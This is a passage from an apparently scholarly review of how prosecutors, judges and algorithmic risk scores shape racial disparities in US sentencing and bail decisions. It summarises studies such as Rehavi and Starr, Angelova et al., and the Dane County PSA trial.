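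Prosecutors mostly did not take over the discretion that judges lost. The average severity of the first charge was 3.8 on a ten-point scale before the guidelines and 4.0 in the last sample, and the share of felons who got some plea concession was 76 per cent before and 75 per cent at the end. Some disparities grew and others shrank. Unemployed felons became 7 to 11 percentage points less likely than others to get a concession on their sentence, though there had been no significant difference before. But single, unemployed, non-white men, who had been much less likely to get one in 1978, no longer were. Miethe concluded that displacement of discretion to prosecutors is "not inevitable", and suggested that office policies and working every day with the same judges and defence lawyers hold prosecutors back.

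That conclusion is sound within the limits of the data, which cover only people convicted in court and include no arrest records. The data therefore can't show whether prosecutors charged the same conduct in the same way. They also weren't precise enough to rule out a modest racial effect. Black felons faced charges 0.29 points more severe than white felons in the last sample, compared with 0.05 points in 1978, but the difference between those two gaps was not statistically significant.

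Vance and Oleson studied the District of Columbia, which adopted sentencing guidelines in 2004, using charging records that one of them had compiled by hand. They measured how often prosecutors dropped or reduced charges and how far the severity level fell. The changes were small and mostly not statistically significant. This is a weaker test than Minnesota's because the District's guidelines were voluntary, so judges lost little discretion that could shift to anyone else.

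Results from other states conflict. After Indiana moved to fixed sentences, plea bargaining rose from 62.4 to 78.4 per cent of cases, according to research that Vance and Oleson cite. Starr and Rehavi describe a study of Ohio in which racial disparity fell in plea bargaining over charges and rose in sentencing, the opposite of what was predicted, though the study did not cover the initial charges.

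### Following federal cases from arrest

Measuring how prosecutors affect sentences requires information about each case from before they made their decisions. Rehavi and Starr (2014), in *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, linked records from four federal agencies for 36,659 Black and white men arrested between 2006 and 2008. They compared men with the same arrest offence, criminal history, age, education and court district, without controlling for the recommended sentence. Those factors explained most of the raw gap between Black and white men's sentences, but Black men's sentences were still about 9 per cent longer.

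They then asked how much of that 9 per cent gap came from the prosecutor's initial choice of charges. Black men had 1.75 times the odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum, compared with similar white men. When Rehavi and Starr also controlled for whether the initial charges carried a mandatory minimum, the gap in the median sentence fell by half, to about 4 per cent. But their charge records missed many mandatory minimums. When they used the Commission's records of the minimums present at sentencing, the gap fell to 3 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and disappeared for the longest sentences. They conclude that charging accounts for more than half of the otherwise unexplained gap, and perhaps nearly all of it.

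That share applies only to the 9 per cent. Arrest offence, criminal record and the other controls account for about three-quarters of the raw difference in sentences, measured in months, but the arrest and criminal records may already be biased, as the inputs to a risk score can be. Starr and Rehavi acknowledge this, and think they are more likely to have understated the total disparity than overstated it. They also avoid calling the unexplained gap discrimination, because arrest codes miss some differences in conduct.

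The result shows that the disparity arises at charging, but not that it moved there. All the arrests were made after 2005, so the data can't show whether prosecutors were more even-handed before the guidelines existed.

### What happened when judges got their discretion back

In January 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines could only be advisory. If binding rules had been holding back biased judges, disparity should have grown after the ruling, and the Commission reported that it did. By its figures, Black men's sentences were 5.5 per cent longer than white men's just before *Booker*, 15.2 per cent longer after it and 19.5 per cent longer after two further rulings in 2007. In a later report, summarised in Gilna's *U.S. Sentencing Commission Report*, the figure for 2012 to 2016 was 19.1 per cent.

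Starr and Rehavi repeated the comparison for 2003 to 2009, controlling for arrest offence instead of the recommended sentence. The racial gap in sentences fell from 12.7 months to 10.6, a change that was not statistically significant. When they switched to a control like the Commission's, the gap in the same cases appeared to double, from 3.2 months to 6.5. This happened because the racial gap in offence levels had narrowed by nearly one level, a difference of about five months in an average case, so recommended sentences had become more equal and actual sentences looked more unequal by comparison.

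They also looked for a sudden break at the date of the ruling, in five federal circuits where the courts had carried on as usual until then. Judges almost immediately began departing from the guidelines in about 40 per cent of cases, up from 30. The racial gap in sentences did not widen, and may have shrunk. Prosecutors, meanwhile, brought more mandatory-minimum charges against Black defendants, and the gap between Black and white defendants in the rate of such charges rose by 6 to 11 percentage points. It looks as if prosecutors who had lost one means of controlling sentences turned to another, but most of the increase came in a single month and it soon faded.

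The Commission's researchers disagreed. In *Why Judges Matter at Sentencing*, Schmitt, Reedt and Blackwell (2013) argue that the law requires judges to start from the recommended range, so a study that omits it does not describe what judges do. The range also reflects a judge's findings about all of a defendant's conduct, whereas an arrest code does not distinguish a small fraud from a huge one. They object that the main charging analysis covered less than a fifth of convicted offenders and left out drug cases, which make up over three-quarters of federal cases with mandatory minimums. They add that nearly half of the defendants charged with crimes carrying a mandatory minimum are no longer subject to it by the time they are sentenced. They also think the effects of *Booker* built up slowly, so a search for a sudden break would miss them.

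Rehavi and Starr partly answer the objection about drug cases. When they added drug and child pornography cases, the gap was 11 to 13 per cent, and it fell to between 4 and 7 per cent once they controlled for mandatory minimums. That leaves a larger unexplained gap than in their main sample. The objection about slow effects is harder to answer, because their method can detect only quick ones. In their reply, *On Estimating Disparity and Inferring Causation*, Starr and Rehavi (2013) show, though, that the sudden-break test finds no increase even with the Commission's preferred controls. They also note that the Commission's researchers had found the gap opening several months before *Booker*, when judges were still bound by the guidelines.

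In *Free at Last?*, Yang (2015) found that after *Booker* ended binding sentencing guidelines, Black defendants' sentences grew by two months relative to white defendants', about 4 per cent of the average sentence. The disparity was greater among judges appointed after the ruling, who had never sentenced under binding guidelines. But prosecutors also responded to judges' new freedom by charging Black defendants with binding mandatory minimums.

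Starr and Rehavi's choice of control is better for testing whether people who did the same thing get the same sentence. The Commission's method tests only whether judges apply the guidelines evenly, and the Commission had said in 2004 that equal treatment of similar conduct would also depend on the stages before sentencing. How much judges contributed to disparities after *Booker* remains in dispute.

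### How far the precedent applies to software

Like a risk score, a sentencing grid gives a judge a recommendation from a fixed formula. An auditor who checks whether judges treat defendants with the same score alike will miss any bias in the score, just as the sentencing studies missed any bias in the recommended range.

The lesson about displacement applies less well to software. A prosecutor picks the charge with a particular defendant's sentence in mind and can bargain over it. An officer who made an arrest five years ago was not trying to influence a risk score, and a developer picks a label without knowing any of the defendants. The sentencing studies provide almost no evidence about how developers choose labels or thresholds. They are more relevant where the person who supplies an input knows how it will affect the result, as with the interviewers in Green's account who played down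 some defendants' risk factors, or possibly police officers, whose booking charges feed into some pretrial scores.

The evidence from Minnesota is a reason not to assume that such people will always use their power to favour one group. But the federal cases show why constraining only the next person along may not help. Starr and Rehavi warn that if prosecutors had to pursue every case to the full, power might pass to the police, whose decisions are even harder to observe. They prefer reducing the mandatory minimums so that the choice of charge matters less. The builders of a risk tool could similarly give less weight to any input that a single official can choose, though the tool might then predict its label less accurately.

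## Comparisons of algorithms with judges on past bail cases

The strongest evidence for automation comes from bail cases that judges have already decided. Researchers work out whom an algorithm would have released and compare the results with those of the judges' decisions.

Bail cases suit comparisons of algorithms with judges because bail judges have fewer aims to weigh. A judge passing sentence may consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so a light sentence for a dangerous defendant may not reflect a bad forecast. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call this the omitted payoff problem in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges. The problem is smaller at the bail stage, where the law generally requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. In New York City, the relevant forecast is whether the defendant will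 return to court, according to Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*.

### How the comparison works

A judge may depart from an algorithm because she wants to jail more or fewer people than its designers did, or because she disagrees with it about which defendants are risky. Only disagreement about risk bears on accuracy, so researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she releases 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores, and the better forecaster is the one whose 80 misbehave less. A judge who was stricter than the designers but ranked defendants as the algorithm does would do as well as the algorithm.

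The judge will have jailed some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would release, so nobody knows what they would have done if released. This is the selective labels problem again. Random assignment of cases offers a way round it, because strict and lenient judges then see the same mix of defendants. The people a lenient judge released include the kind a strict judge would have jailed, and their behaviour is on record.

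If a judge released everybody, that judge's cases would show the misconduct rate of all defendants. No judge does that, but some release more than 95 per cent. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to 100 per cent. They then repeated this for only the defendants who scored below a given cut-off, to estimate how much misconduct the algorithm would have allowed at lower release rates. These estimates depend heavily on the random assignment of cases to judges. Without it, they could say only that between 0 and 98 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm.

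### The New York simulation

The best-known comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Ludwig, Mullainathan, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and two others. They trained an algorithm on New York bail cases. In their simulation, the algorithm could jail as many people as the judges did and cut crime, which here mostly means missed court dates, by up to 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. It could do this while reducing racial disparities among those jailed.

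According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, the judges erred by releasing defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges detained additional people from all levels of risk, rather than just the next-riskiest. Judges also gave heavy weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

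Kleinberg's team also trained a model to copy the judges' decisions instead of predicting misconduct, and even that model reduced crime more than the judges had. It reproduced their usual decisions without their inconsistencies. But it would also reproduce any consistent bias in those decisions, as would a program trained on officers' search decisions.

Later work on the same data supports a narrower version of this result. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) assumed less about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20 per cent of them made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges with an algorithm in the kinds of cases where they made those mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. Replacing them in every case gave better or worse results depending on how policymakers weighed jailing people against preventing misconduct.

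### Judges who override a tool

The New York algorithm existed only in the simulation. Angelova and colleagues studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who had seen a real tool's scores for years. Their data cover 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool added up points for age, criminal record and similar facts, and recommended detention for the 16 per cent of defendants with the highest score for risk of a new arrest. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. They overrode the tool in 12 per cent of cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent of those where it recommended detention.

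At the judges' existing release rates, these overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent, compared with using the tool alone. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, while the other 10 per cent beat it on both accuracy and racial fairness. Nearly 70 per cent of all the judges did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90 and 10 per cent findings in the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

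The comparison of judges with the tool is more robust than the comparison with random release. When Angelova and colleagues changed how they drew the line or adjusted for the timing of cases, the share of judges who did worse than the tool stayed between 87 and 98 per cent, while the share who did worse than random release ranged from 41 to 92 per cent.

Judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those misbehaved. Extending the line gives an estimated rate of 14.7 per cent if judges had released everybody. Incidents would still have risen from about 13 to nearly 15 per 100 defendants, because more people would have been free. If the 14.7 per cent estimate is exact, only about 9 per cent of the people in jail would have misbehaved, so the judges jailed safer people than they released. But the estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true rate were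 15.7 per cent, about 15 per cent of the people in jail would have misbehaved, much the same as those released.

A release against the tool's recommendation may also not be a deliberate override by the judge, because the study counts anyone who left jail before trial as released, including people who paid bail. Of the defendants released although the tool recommended detention, 82 per cent had been given money bail. Some judges may have set a sum they thought the defendant couldn't raise. The outcome still follows from the judge's choice, but it also depends partly on whether the defendant can pay.

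### What separates the better judges

The better judges overrode the tool no less often than the others, and they used facts the tool also had, such as age and prior arrests, in much the same way as the others did. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict which judges were better, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Luck does not explain the difference, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

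The difference seems to come from how judges used information the tool lacked. Weaker judges were harsher on defendants with an out-of-state address, which predicts risk poorly, and more lenient on defendants whose reports noted aggravating factors, which predict it better. They set money bail about 10 percentage points more often than better judges did for defendants with the same score. Better judges more often ordered supervision, drug treatment or no contact with the victim.

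Angelova and colleagues also found that weaker judges became stricter after hearing the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates barely moved. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one for white defendants, although misconduct among the people they released hardly changed. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the weaker ones reported giving more weight to race, and the better ones to mental health, addiction and money.

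These comparisons use a looser grouping than the headline figures. The "better" group includes every judge except those whom the data showed to be at least 90 per cent likely to be worse than the tool, and the group heard about a fifth of the cases. The profile of judges who override the tool well is therefore only suggestive, but a ban on overrides would lose the better decisions of some judges who improve on the formula.

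### Measuring racial discrimination directly

More accurate forecasts are not necessarily less biased. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) asked whether New York judges released Black and white defendants at the same rate when the defendants were equally likely to misbehave. They estimated that discrimination accounts for about two-thirds of the gap in release rates between the two groups.

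A hypothetical example shows how such a comparison can work when nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved. Suppose a judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants. She releases 80 of the white defendants, of whom 12 misbehave, and 70 of the Black defendants, of whom 14 misbehave. Suppose also that the extended lines, drawn separately for each race, imply that 20 of the white defendants and 25 of the Black defendants would have misbehaved if everybody had been released. Then she released 68 of the 80 harmless white defendants, or 85 per cent, and 56 of the 75 harmless Black defendants, or about 75 per cent. She treated harmless defendants differently by race, and this can be calculated without knowing which individuals in jail were harmless.

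In the real data, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues attribute 4.2 points of that gap, or 62 per cent, to discrimination, and their most conservative estimate is that 87 per cent of judges discriminated. The gap was larger among stricter judges. When they compared only defendants with similar charges and records, the estimate fell from 4.2 points to 3.5. The smaller number is misleading for the same reason that a sentencing gap is misleading when it controls for the recommended sentence.

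They found two causes. Judges applied a tougher standard to Black defendants, and they also used race, or things associated with it, to judge risk. Replacing the judge with a formula can remove the tougher standard, but the formula may still treat a harmless person as risky because people with similar records often are. The three economists later used a similar method on a sophisticated machine-learning algorithm in New York and found that it discriminated against Black defendants even though its training data did not include race or ethnicity.

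That does not contradict the 2018 simulation, because an algorithm can leave a racial gap that is smaller than the judges' gap. In the mid-Atlantic city, the gap between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk was larger for about two-thirds of the judges than for the tool, and smaller for the other third. Automation would therefore have reduced this bias relative to most of the judges and increased it relative to the rest.

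Such measurements can also be used without an algorithm. In a simulation by Arnold and colleagues, setting release quotas by race for the most discriminatory judges reduced average discrimination by 36 per cent, and setting them for every judge nearly eliminated it.

### How far the results depend on the record

All these studies evaluate bail decisions by recorded misconduct. In the mid-Atlantic city, 83 per cent of the released defendants with recorded misconduct had a new arrest, and the other 17 per cent had only missed court.

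Suppose a judge releases Andre against the tool's recommendation because she thinks police in his neighbourhood arrest teenagers for very little. If she is right, they may well arrest him again for very little, and the study will count her decision as a mistake. The tool, which was trained on arrests, will appear to have been right to score him as risky. A comparison that favours the algorithm therefore assumes that arrest records are about equally reliable for everybody.

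The same assumption affects the measurement of discrimination. Arnold and colleagues say that over-policing of Black neighbourhoods may help explain why Black defendants have higher recorded risk, and that they deliberately hold such causes fixed to isolate what bail judges add. If some of the extra recorded risk is not real, part of the one-third of the gap that they do not call discrimination is also unjustified, and their estimate of discrimination is probably too low.

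Angelova and colleagues anticipated some of this and repeated their comparison with other outcomes and within racial groups.

| Outcome or group | Judges who did worse than the tool | Judges who did worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Any misconduct, all defendants | 90% | 69% |
| New arrest only | 89% | 84% |
| New arrest for violence only | 94% | 92% |
| Missed court date only | 76% | 20% |
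| Any misconduct, white defendants | 92% | 86% |
| Any misconduct, non-white defendants | 80% | 44% |

Differences in how readily police arrest people of different races can't explain the results by race, because a judge's non-white defendants are compared with the tool's non-white defendants. Four in five judges did worse than the tool in this comparison. Differences in policing within a group, such as between one Black neighbourhood and another, could still matter.

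Missed court dates are the most useful check, because courts record them whether or not police are patrolling. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recommend trusting this kind of outcome more than arrests for that reason. On this measure the tool still beat 76 per cent of the judges, and it may have been at a disadvantage, since Angelova and colleagues ranked defendants by its score for new arrests even when measuring missed court dates. But only a fifth of the judges did worse than random release, so the claim that most judges do no better than chance depends on using arrests as the outcome. An advocate of automation would do better to rely on the 76 per cent figure and on the New York simulation, whose main outcome was also failure to appear.

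### The current balance

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence comparing algorithms with people is mixed. In laboratory studies, volunteers who read short descriptions of defendants sometimes predicted reoffending as well as an algorithm did. In the best-known study, volunteers learned after each guess whether they were right. Judges cannot expect such feedback, and volunteers did considerably worse in studies without it. Among comparisons with real judges, a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, found an algorithm's recommendations worse than the judge's own decisions.

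Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different tools. Most tools in use are simple point systems, and reviews of six pretrial instruments found accuracy of 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. More sophisticated software might not change much, though. When Angelova and colleagues substituted a machine-learning model like the one from New York, misconduct fell by only another 0.4 points.

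A simulation on past cases also assumes that automating the bail decision would not have changed how anyone else behaved. Prosecutors changed their charging after *Booker*, at least for a while, and police or court staff might respond to an automatic bail decision in ways that past records can't show. In the mid-Atlantic city, pretrial officers could already recommend, with a supervisor's approval, that the judge depart from the tool. They did so in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention.

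## Field studies of judges who are given risk scores

The simulations on past bail cases replace the judge with an algorithm, which courts almost never do. Instead, courts give the judge a score, which the judge can follow, ignore or cite when convenient. The best evidence on the effects of giving judges scores comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

### The Dane County trial

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a judge decides whether the defendant can leave on a signature bond, a promise to return to court, or must first deposit cash bail. The PSA uses nine facts: the defendant's age and eight details of the charge and criminal record, such as past convictions and missed court dates. A formula turns them into two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no warning about violence. A second formula, the decision-making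 framework, converts the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail. Local officials adjust this second formula to the county's resources and tolerance for risk, so they can make the recommendations harsher without changing the scores.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the trial assigned cases. A clerk numbered them in the order they arrived. Staff gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them if the number was even, and the judge decided without it if the number was odd. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The trial included cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

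Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40 per cent of the trial's cases. They report in their 2024 preprint that the judge had a PSA in 948 of these cases and not in the other 943.

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
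| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Judges who had not seen the recommendation made a different decision from the one recommended in slightly over 30 per cent of cases. Seeing it raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points. The share of defendants who got a signature bond stayed at about 75 per cent, so the score changed which defendants had to pay for release more than it changed how many did.

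To find out whether those changes were improvements, the researchers had to deal with the selective labels problem. A judge can err by giving a signature bond to somebody who is then arrested again, or by setting cash bail for somebody who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. The records show only the first kind of error. Because the trial split cases at random, both groups should contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If a larger share of one group got signature bonds and stayed out of trouble, a correspondingly smaller share of that group must have faced cash bail unnecessarily.

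In the counts published by Imai and colleagues, from a slightly earlier version of the data, 211 of the 943 defendants whose judge was not given the PSA (22.4 per cent) got a signature bond and were arrested again, compared with 202 of the 948 whose judge was given it (21.3 per cent). Defendants who got a signature bond and were not arrested again made up 52.4 per cent of the first group and 53.1 per cent of the second, so needless cash bail was 0.7 percentage points lower with the PSA. Both differences favour the PSA, but they are small enough to be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy overall, or among white, non-white, male or female defendants.

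They also asked how the PSA would have done alone. No court let it decide, so they could calculate only a range for most of its errors. Even so, following the PSA alone would clearly have meant cash bail for substantially more people who would not have been arrested again than the judge's decisions did. For non-white defendants, its total error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's. If a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by an arrest, the judge is the better choice. Below that ratio, the data don't show which is better, and the PSA alone was not clearly better at any weighting.

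Some of the extra errors come from the threshold for recommending cash bail, which officials chose, so this result is less damaging to the PSA's scores than it looks. The simulations compared judge and algorithm at the same release rate, but Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge with the recommendation as Dane County had set it, which was stricter than the judge. Without the PSA, the judge required cash bail in 25.2 per cent of cases, and the PSA would have recommended it in 36.5 per cent of the same cases.

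The same paper tested Llama 3, an open language model that Meta released in 2024. The researchers gave it the PSA's inputs and asked whether to release each defendant or impose cash bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge, and recommended more needless bail in every subgroup. This is a fair result for one prompt and one 2024 model working without the police affidavit that the judge had read, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models available now.

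### The final results

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported on the full trial and found that judges moved towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58 per cent when the judge didn't. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

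In the PSA group, 28 per cent of defendants were arrested again before their case ended, against 27 per cent in the other group. That difference was not significant, and neither were the differences in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. The earlier analysis by Imai and colleagues had found hints that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men with high scores. That would have widened an existing gap between the sexes, although sex is not an input to the PSA. The earlier analysis had also found little effect on racial gaps, and the final results are consistent with that.

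Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. One is that the PSA sorted defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. The other is that bail made little difference to behaviour. They estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on bail. If that is right, even a perfect score could have improved results for only those defendants.

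In January 2020, four years before the final report, the county began supplying the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

### The same tool in Utah

In a second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, judges who had not seen the score differed from the tool in the opposite direction, usually by being harsher. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests in *Triage Score*. Utah judges make this decision online from a written file, without a hearing or lawyers. They imposed cash bail against a recommendation of release in 52.7 per cent of all cases when they had not seen the PSA, and in 46.1 per cent when they had. Release without bail rose from 18.3 to 23.6 per cent of cases.

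The PSA made Utah judges more lenient on average, whereas in Dane County it made judges stricter with high-scoring defendants and barely changed the overall bail rate. A score's effect on a court depends on where local officials set the threshold and how harsh the judges already are.

Whether the Utah judges decided better with the PSA depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. The more harm one assumes, the wider the range of other assumptions under which judges with the PSA decided better. Imai and colleagues also object that the PSA estimates what a defendant will do if released, when a judge needs to know whether bail would change that. Some defendants would be arrested with or without bail, and some would not be arrested in either case. Some would be arrested only if released without bail, and others only if the judge imposed it, perhaps because bail made their lives worse.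 Bail prevents a crime in only one of these four groups, and defendants in different groups can have the same risk score.

### Virginia judges and young defendants

Sentencing gives judges more reasons to depart from a score, because punishment depends on blame as well as risk. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies so that judges would keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people who scored just below the cut-off with people who scored just above it, two groups that were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Judges clearly responded to the recommendations, although they diverted fewer than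 half of the people recommended for diversion.

However, the overall incarceration rate did not change after judges began receiving the scores, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Stevenson and Doleac considered why the scores did not reduce reoffending. Prison might have made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, cancelling the gain from locking them up, but they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. The scores might have been useless. Even a new model the researchers built explained less than 3 per cent of the variation in reoffending, but both tools could still sort many defendants by risk. The best-supported explanation is that judges were lenient to the young. Youth is among the strongest predictors of crime, so it raises the score, but by long tradition it also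 reduces blame. The scores made young defendants 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older ones. If judges had fully followed the scores, the increase would have been 15 points.

The version that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) published under the same title reaches the same main conclusion, that there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. Its simulations suggest that if judges had strictly followed the risk scores, incarceration would have fallen but young defendants would have received longer sentences.

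The 2019 working paper found no evidence that the scores widened racial disparities across the state, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase. In the courts where judges responded most to the scores, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Black defendants had higher scores, and judges were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score. The abstract of the published version doesn't mention race, but a later study of Kentucky cites the paper, then forthcoming, for that difference in leniency.

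### What a recommendation adds to a score

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) examines a change in Kentucky, where judges already received a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, they also began to receive a recommendation not to set money bail for defendants whose risk was low or moderate. The predictions did not change. If judges were using the tool only for information, the recommendation should have made no difference, because it gave them no new information.

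Decisions not to set money bail rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50 per cent, for low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk defendants, for whom there was no new recommendation. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation let judges share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a violent crime. In Virginia, sentences for sex offenders fell overall, even though the separate risk score for them allowed only longer sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suspected that a low score may have similarly protected lenient judges from political attack.

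Among defendants with identical scores, Black defendants gained less from the Kentucky recommendation than white defendants, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. The gap across the state would have widened even if every judge had treated Black and white defendants alike. The result for a defendant is the same as if one judge had discriminated, but an auditor looking for a prejudiced judge would miss it.

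### Judges who follow the tool more often

If overrides let bias back in, judges who override less should produce smaller disparities. In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found that racial gaps in detention shrank as judges followed the tool's recommendations more often. Fifteen per cent of judges followed release recommendations less than 40 per cent of the time, while 22 per cent did so more than 70 per cent of the time. Judges with high compliance released over three times as many defendants as those with low compliance, and reoffending was no higher among their defendants.

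This is the best field evidence for following the tool, and it fits the simulations. But the judges chose how far to follow it, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Judges who trust the tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways that affect release and racial gaps, and what the researchers knew about the judges left half of the variation in compliance unexplained. They did find that judges who departed from a recommendation often penalised a criminal record or a serious charge more heavily than the tool did.

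Other courts have had trouble getting judges to use a tool. Copp, Casey and colleagues (2022) found little evidence that a tool shortened detention or increased release without money bail in a large county in the south-eastern United States, mostly because judges chose harsher conditions than it recommended. Researchers also found limited reliance on the release assessment in felony cases in New York City, the source of the data for the best-known simulation (Davis Vanguard, *Judges in NYC Overrule Pretrial Release Recommendations, Study Finds*, 2025).

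### Why judges override

For *The Intuitive-Override Model* (2021), DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three places that had adopted the PSA early. The judges mostly liked it, but several saw it as a help to less experienced colleagues and as confirmation of what they would have decided anyway. They described overriding it when a case involved a weapon or when the defendant had known mental health problems. In domestic violence cases they wanted the victim's statement and the police report, which the PSA leaves out. One judge was inclined to override the very high scores that people repeatedly arrested as public nuisances got for missing court dates, because jailing them seemed pointless to her.

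Most of the judges thought that a tool without race among its inputs would either reduce racial disparities or leave them unchanged. A few disagreed, and one pointed out that police stop and arrest men of colour more often, so a conviction on their record might show more about policing than about them. Judges can remove this bias by overriding the score to discount such a record, but they can also introduce bias through overrides, so the number of overrides doesn't show whether they reduce or increase bias.

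Another judge guessed that judges are right half the time, the tool 60 per cent of the time, and the two together about 80 per cent. The trial in Dane County does not support the hope that the two do better together.

Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts and found that they cited scores selectively, to justify harsh conditions. The judges had heavy caseloads, a duty both to protect the public and to impose the least restrictive conditions, and voters or journalists watching. A high score helped them defend a decision to detain, whereas in Albright's account the score helps judges defend leniency. Because a judge may decide first and cite the score afterwards, agreement between judge and tool is a poor measure of the tool's influence.

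Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people working in pretrial systems in eight jurisdictions, points out that pretrial officers, like judges, can override the tool. A judge may therefore receive a recommendation that an officer has already adjusted.

### Overrides and the weight given to risk

Judges have many aims, so a departure from the score need not be a mistake about risk. Experiments with lay participants remove most of that ambiguity by asking them only to predict what a defendant will do. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants who saw an algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the algorithm. The advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions about high-risk defendants differed by race. In another laboratory study,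 participants changed their prediction in response to advice in only 7 per cent of cases. Lay participants with nothing at stake are a rough guide to judges, but the experiments suggest that some overrides are bad predictions.

A score can change racial disparities by making judges give more weight to risk, or by changing how they treat Black and white defendants with the same score. Studies often mix these up. Suppose 40 of 100 Black defendants and 20 of 100 white defendants have high scores. Before the court had scores, judges jailed 30 per cent of each group. With scores, they jail 60 per cent of high scorers and 10 per cent of everyone else, which comes to 30 Black defendants and 20 white ones. Giving more weight to risk has created a gap of 10 points, even though every judge treats defendants with equal scores equally.

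Suppose that judges also override high scores more readily for white defendants, and jail only 40 per cent of the white high scorers. The number of white defendants jailed falls to 16, and the gap grows to 14 points. The extra four points come from bias in the overrides. An auditor who compared only people with equal scores would find those four points and miss the other ten. Whether the ten points are also bias depends on whether the scores overstate the risk that Black defendants pose, which in turn depends on the records used to calculate them.

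Both effects appear in the Virginia courts that responded most to the scores, where Black defendants had higher scores and also got less leniency at the same score. A court could reduce the bias in overrides by asking judges for reasons and comparing their decisions at each score, but this would not change the weight given to risk, which is a choice about what bail or punishment is for. Stricter compliance with the scores might even increase that weight.

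### Why the simulations promised more

No field study has found a cut in crime close to the one the New York simulation predicted. The most obvious reason is that the simulation assumes the algorithm's recommendations are always followed. In the interim Dane County data, judges who saw the PSA agreed with it in about 6 more decisions per 100, which makes a large effect unlikely even if every change was right. If judges' overrides mostly make decisions worse, as in the mid-Atlantic city, allowing them loses much of the gain.

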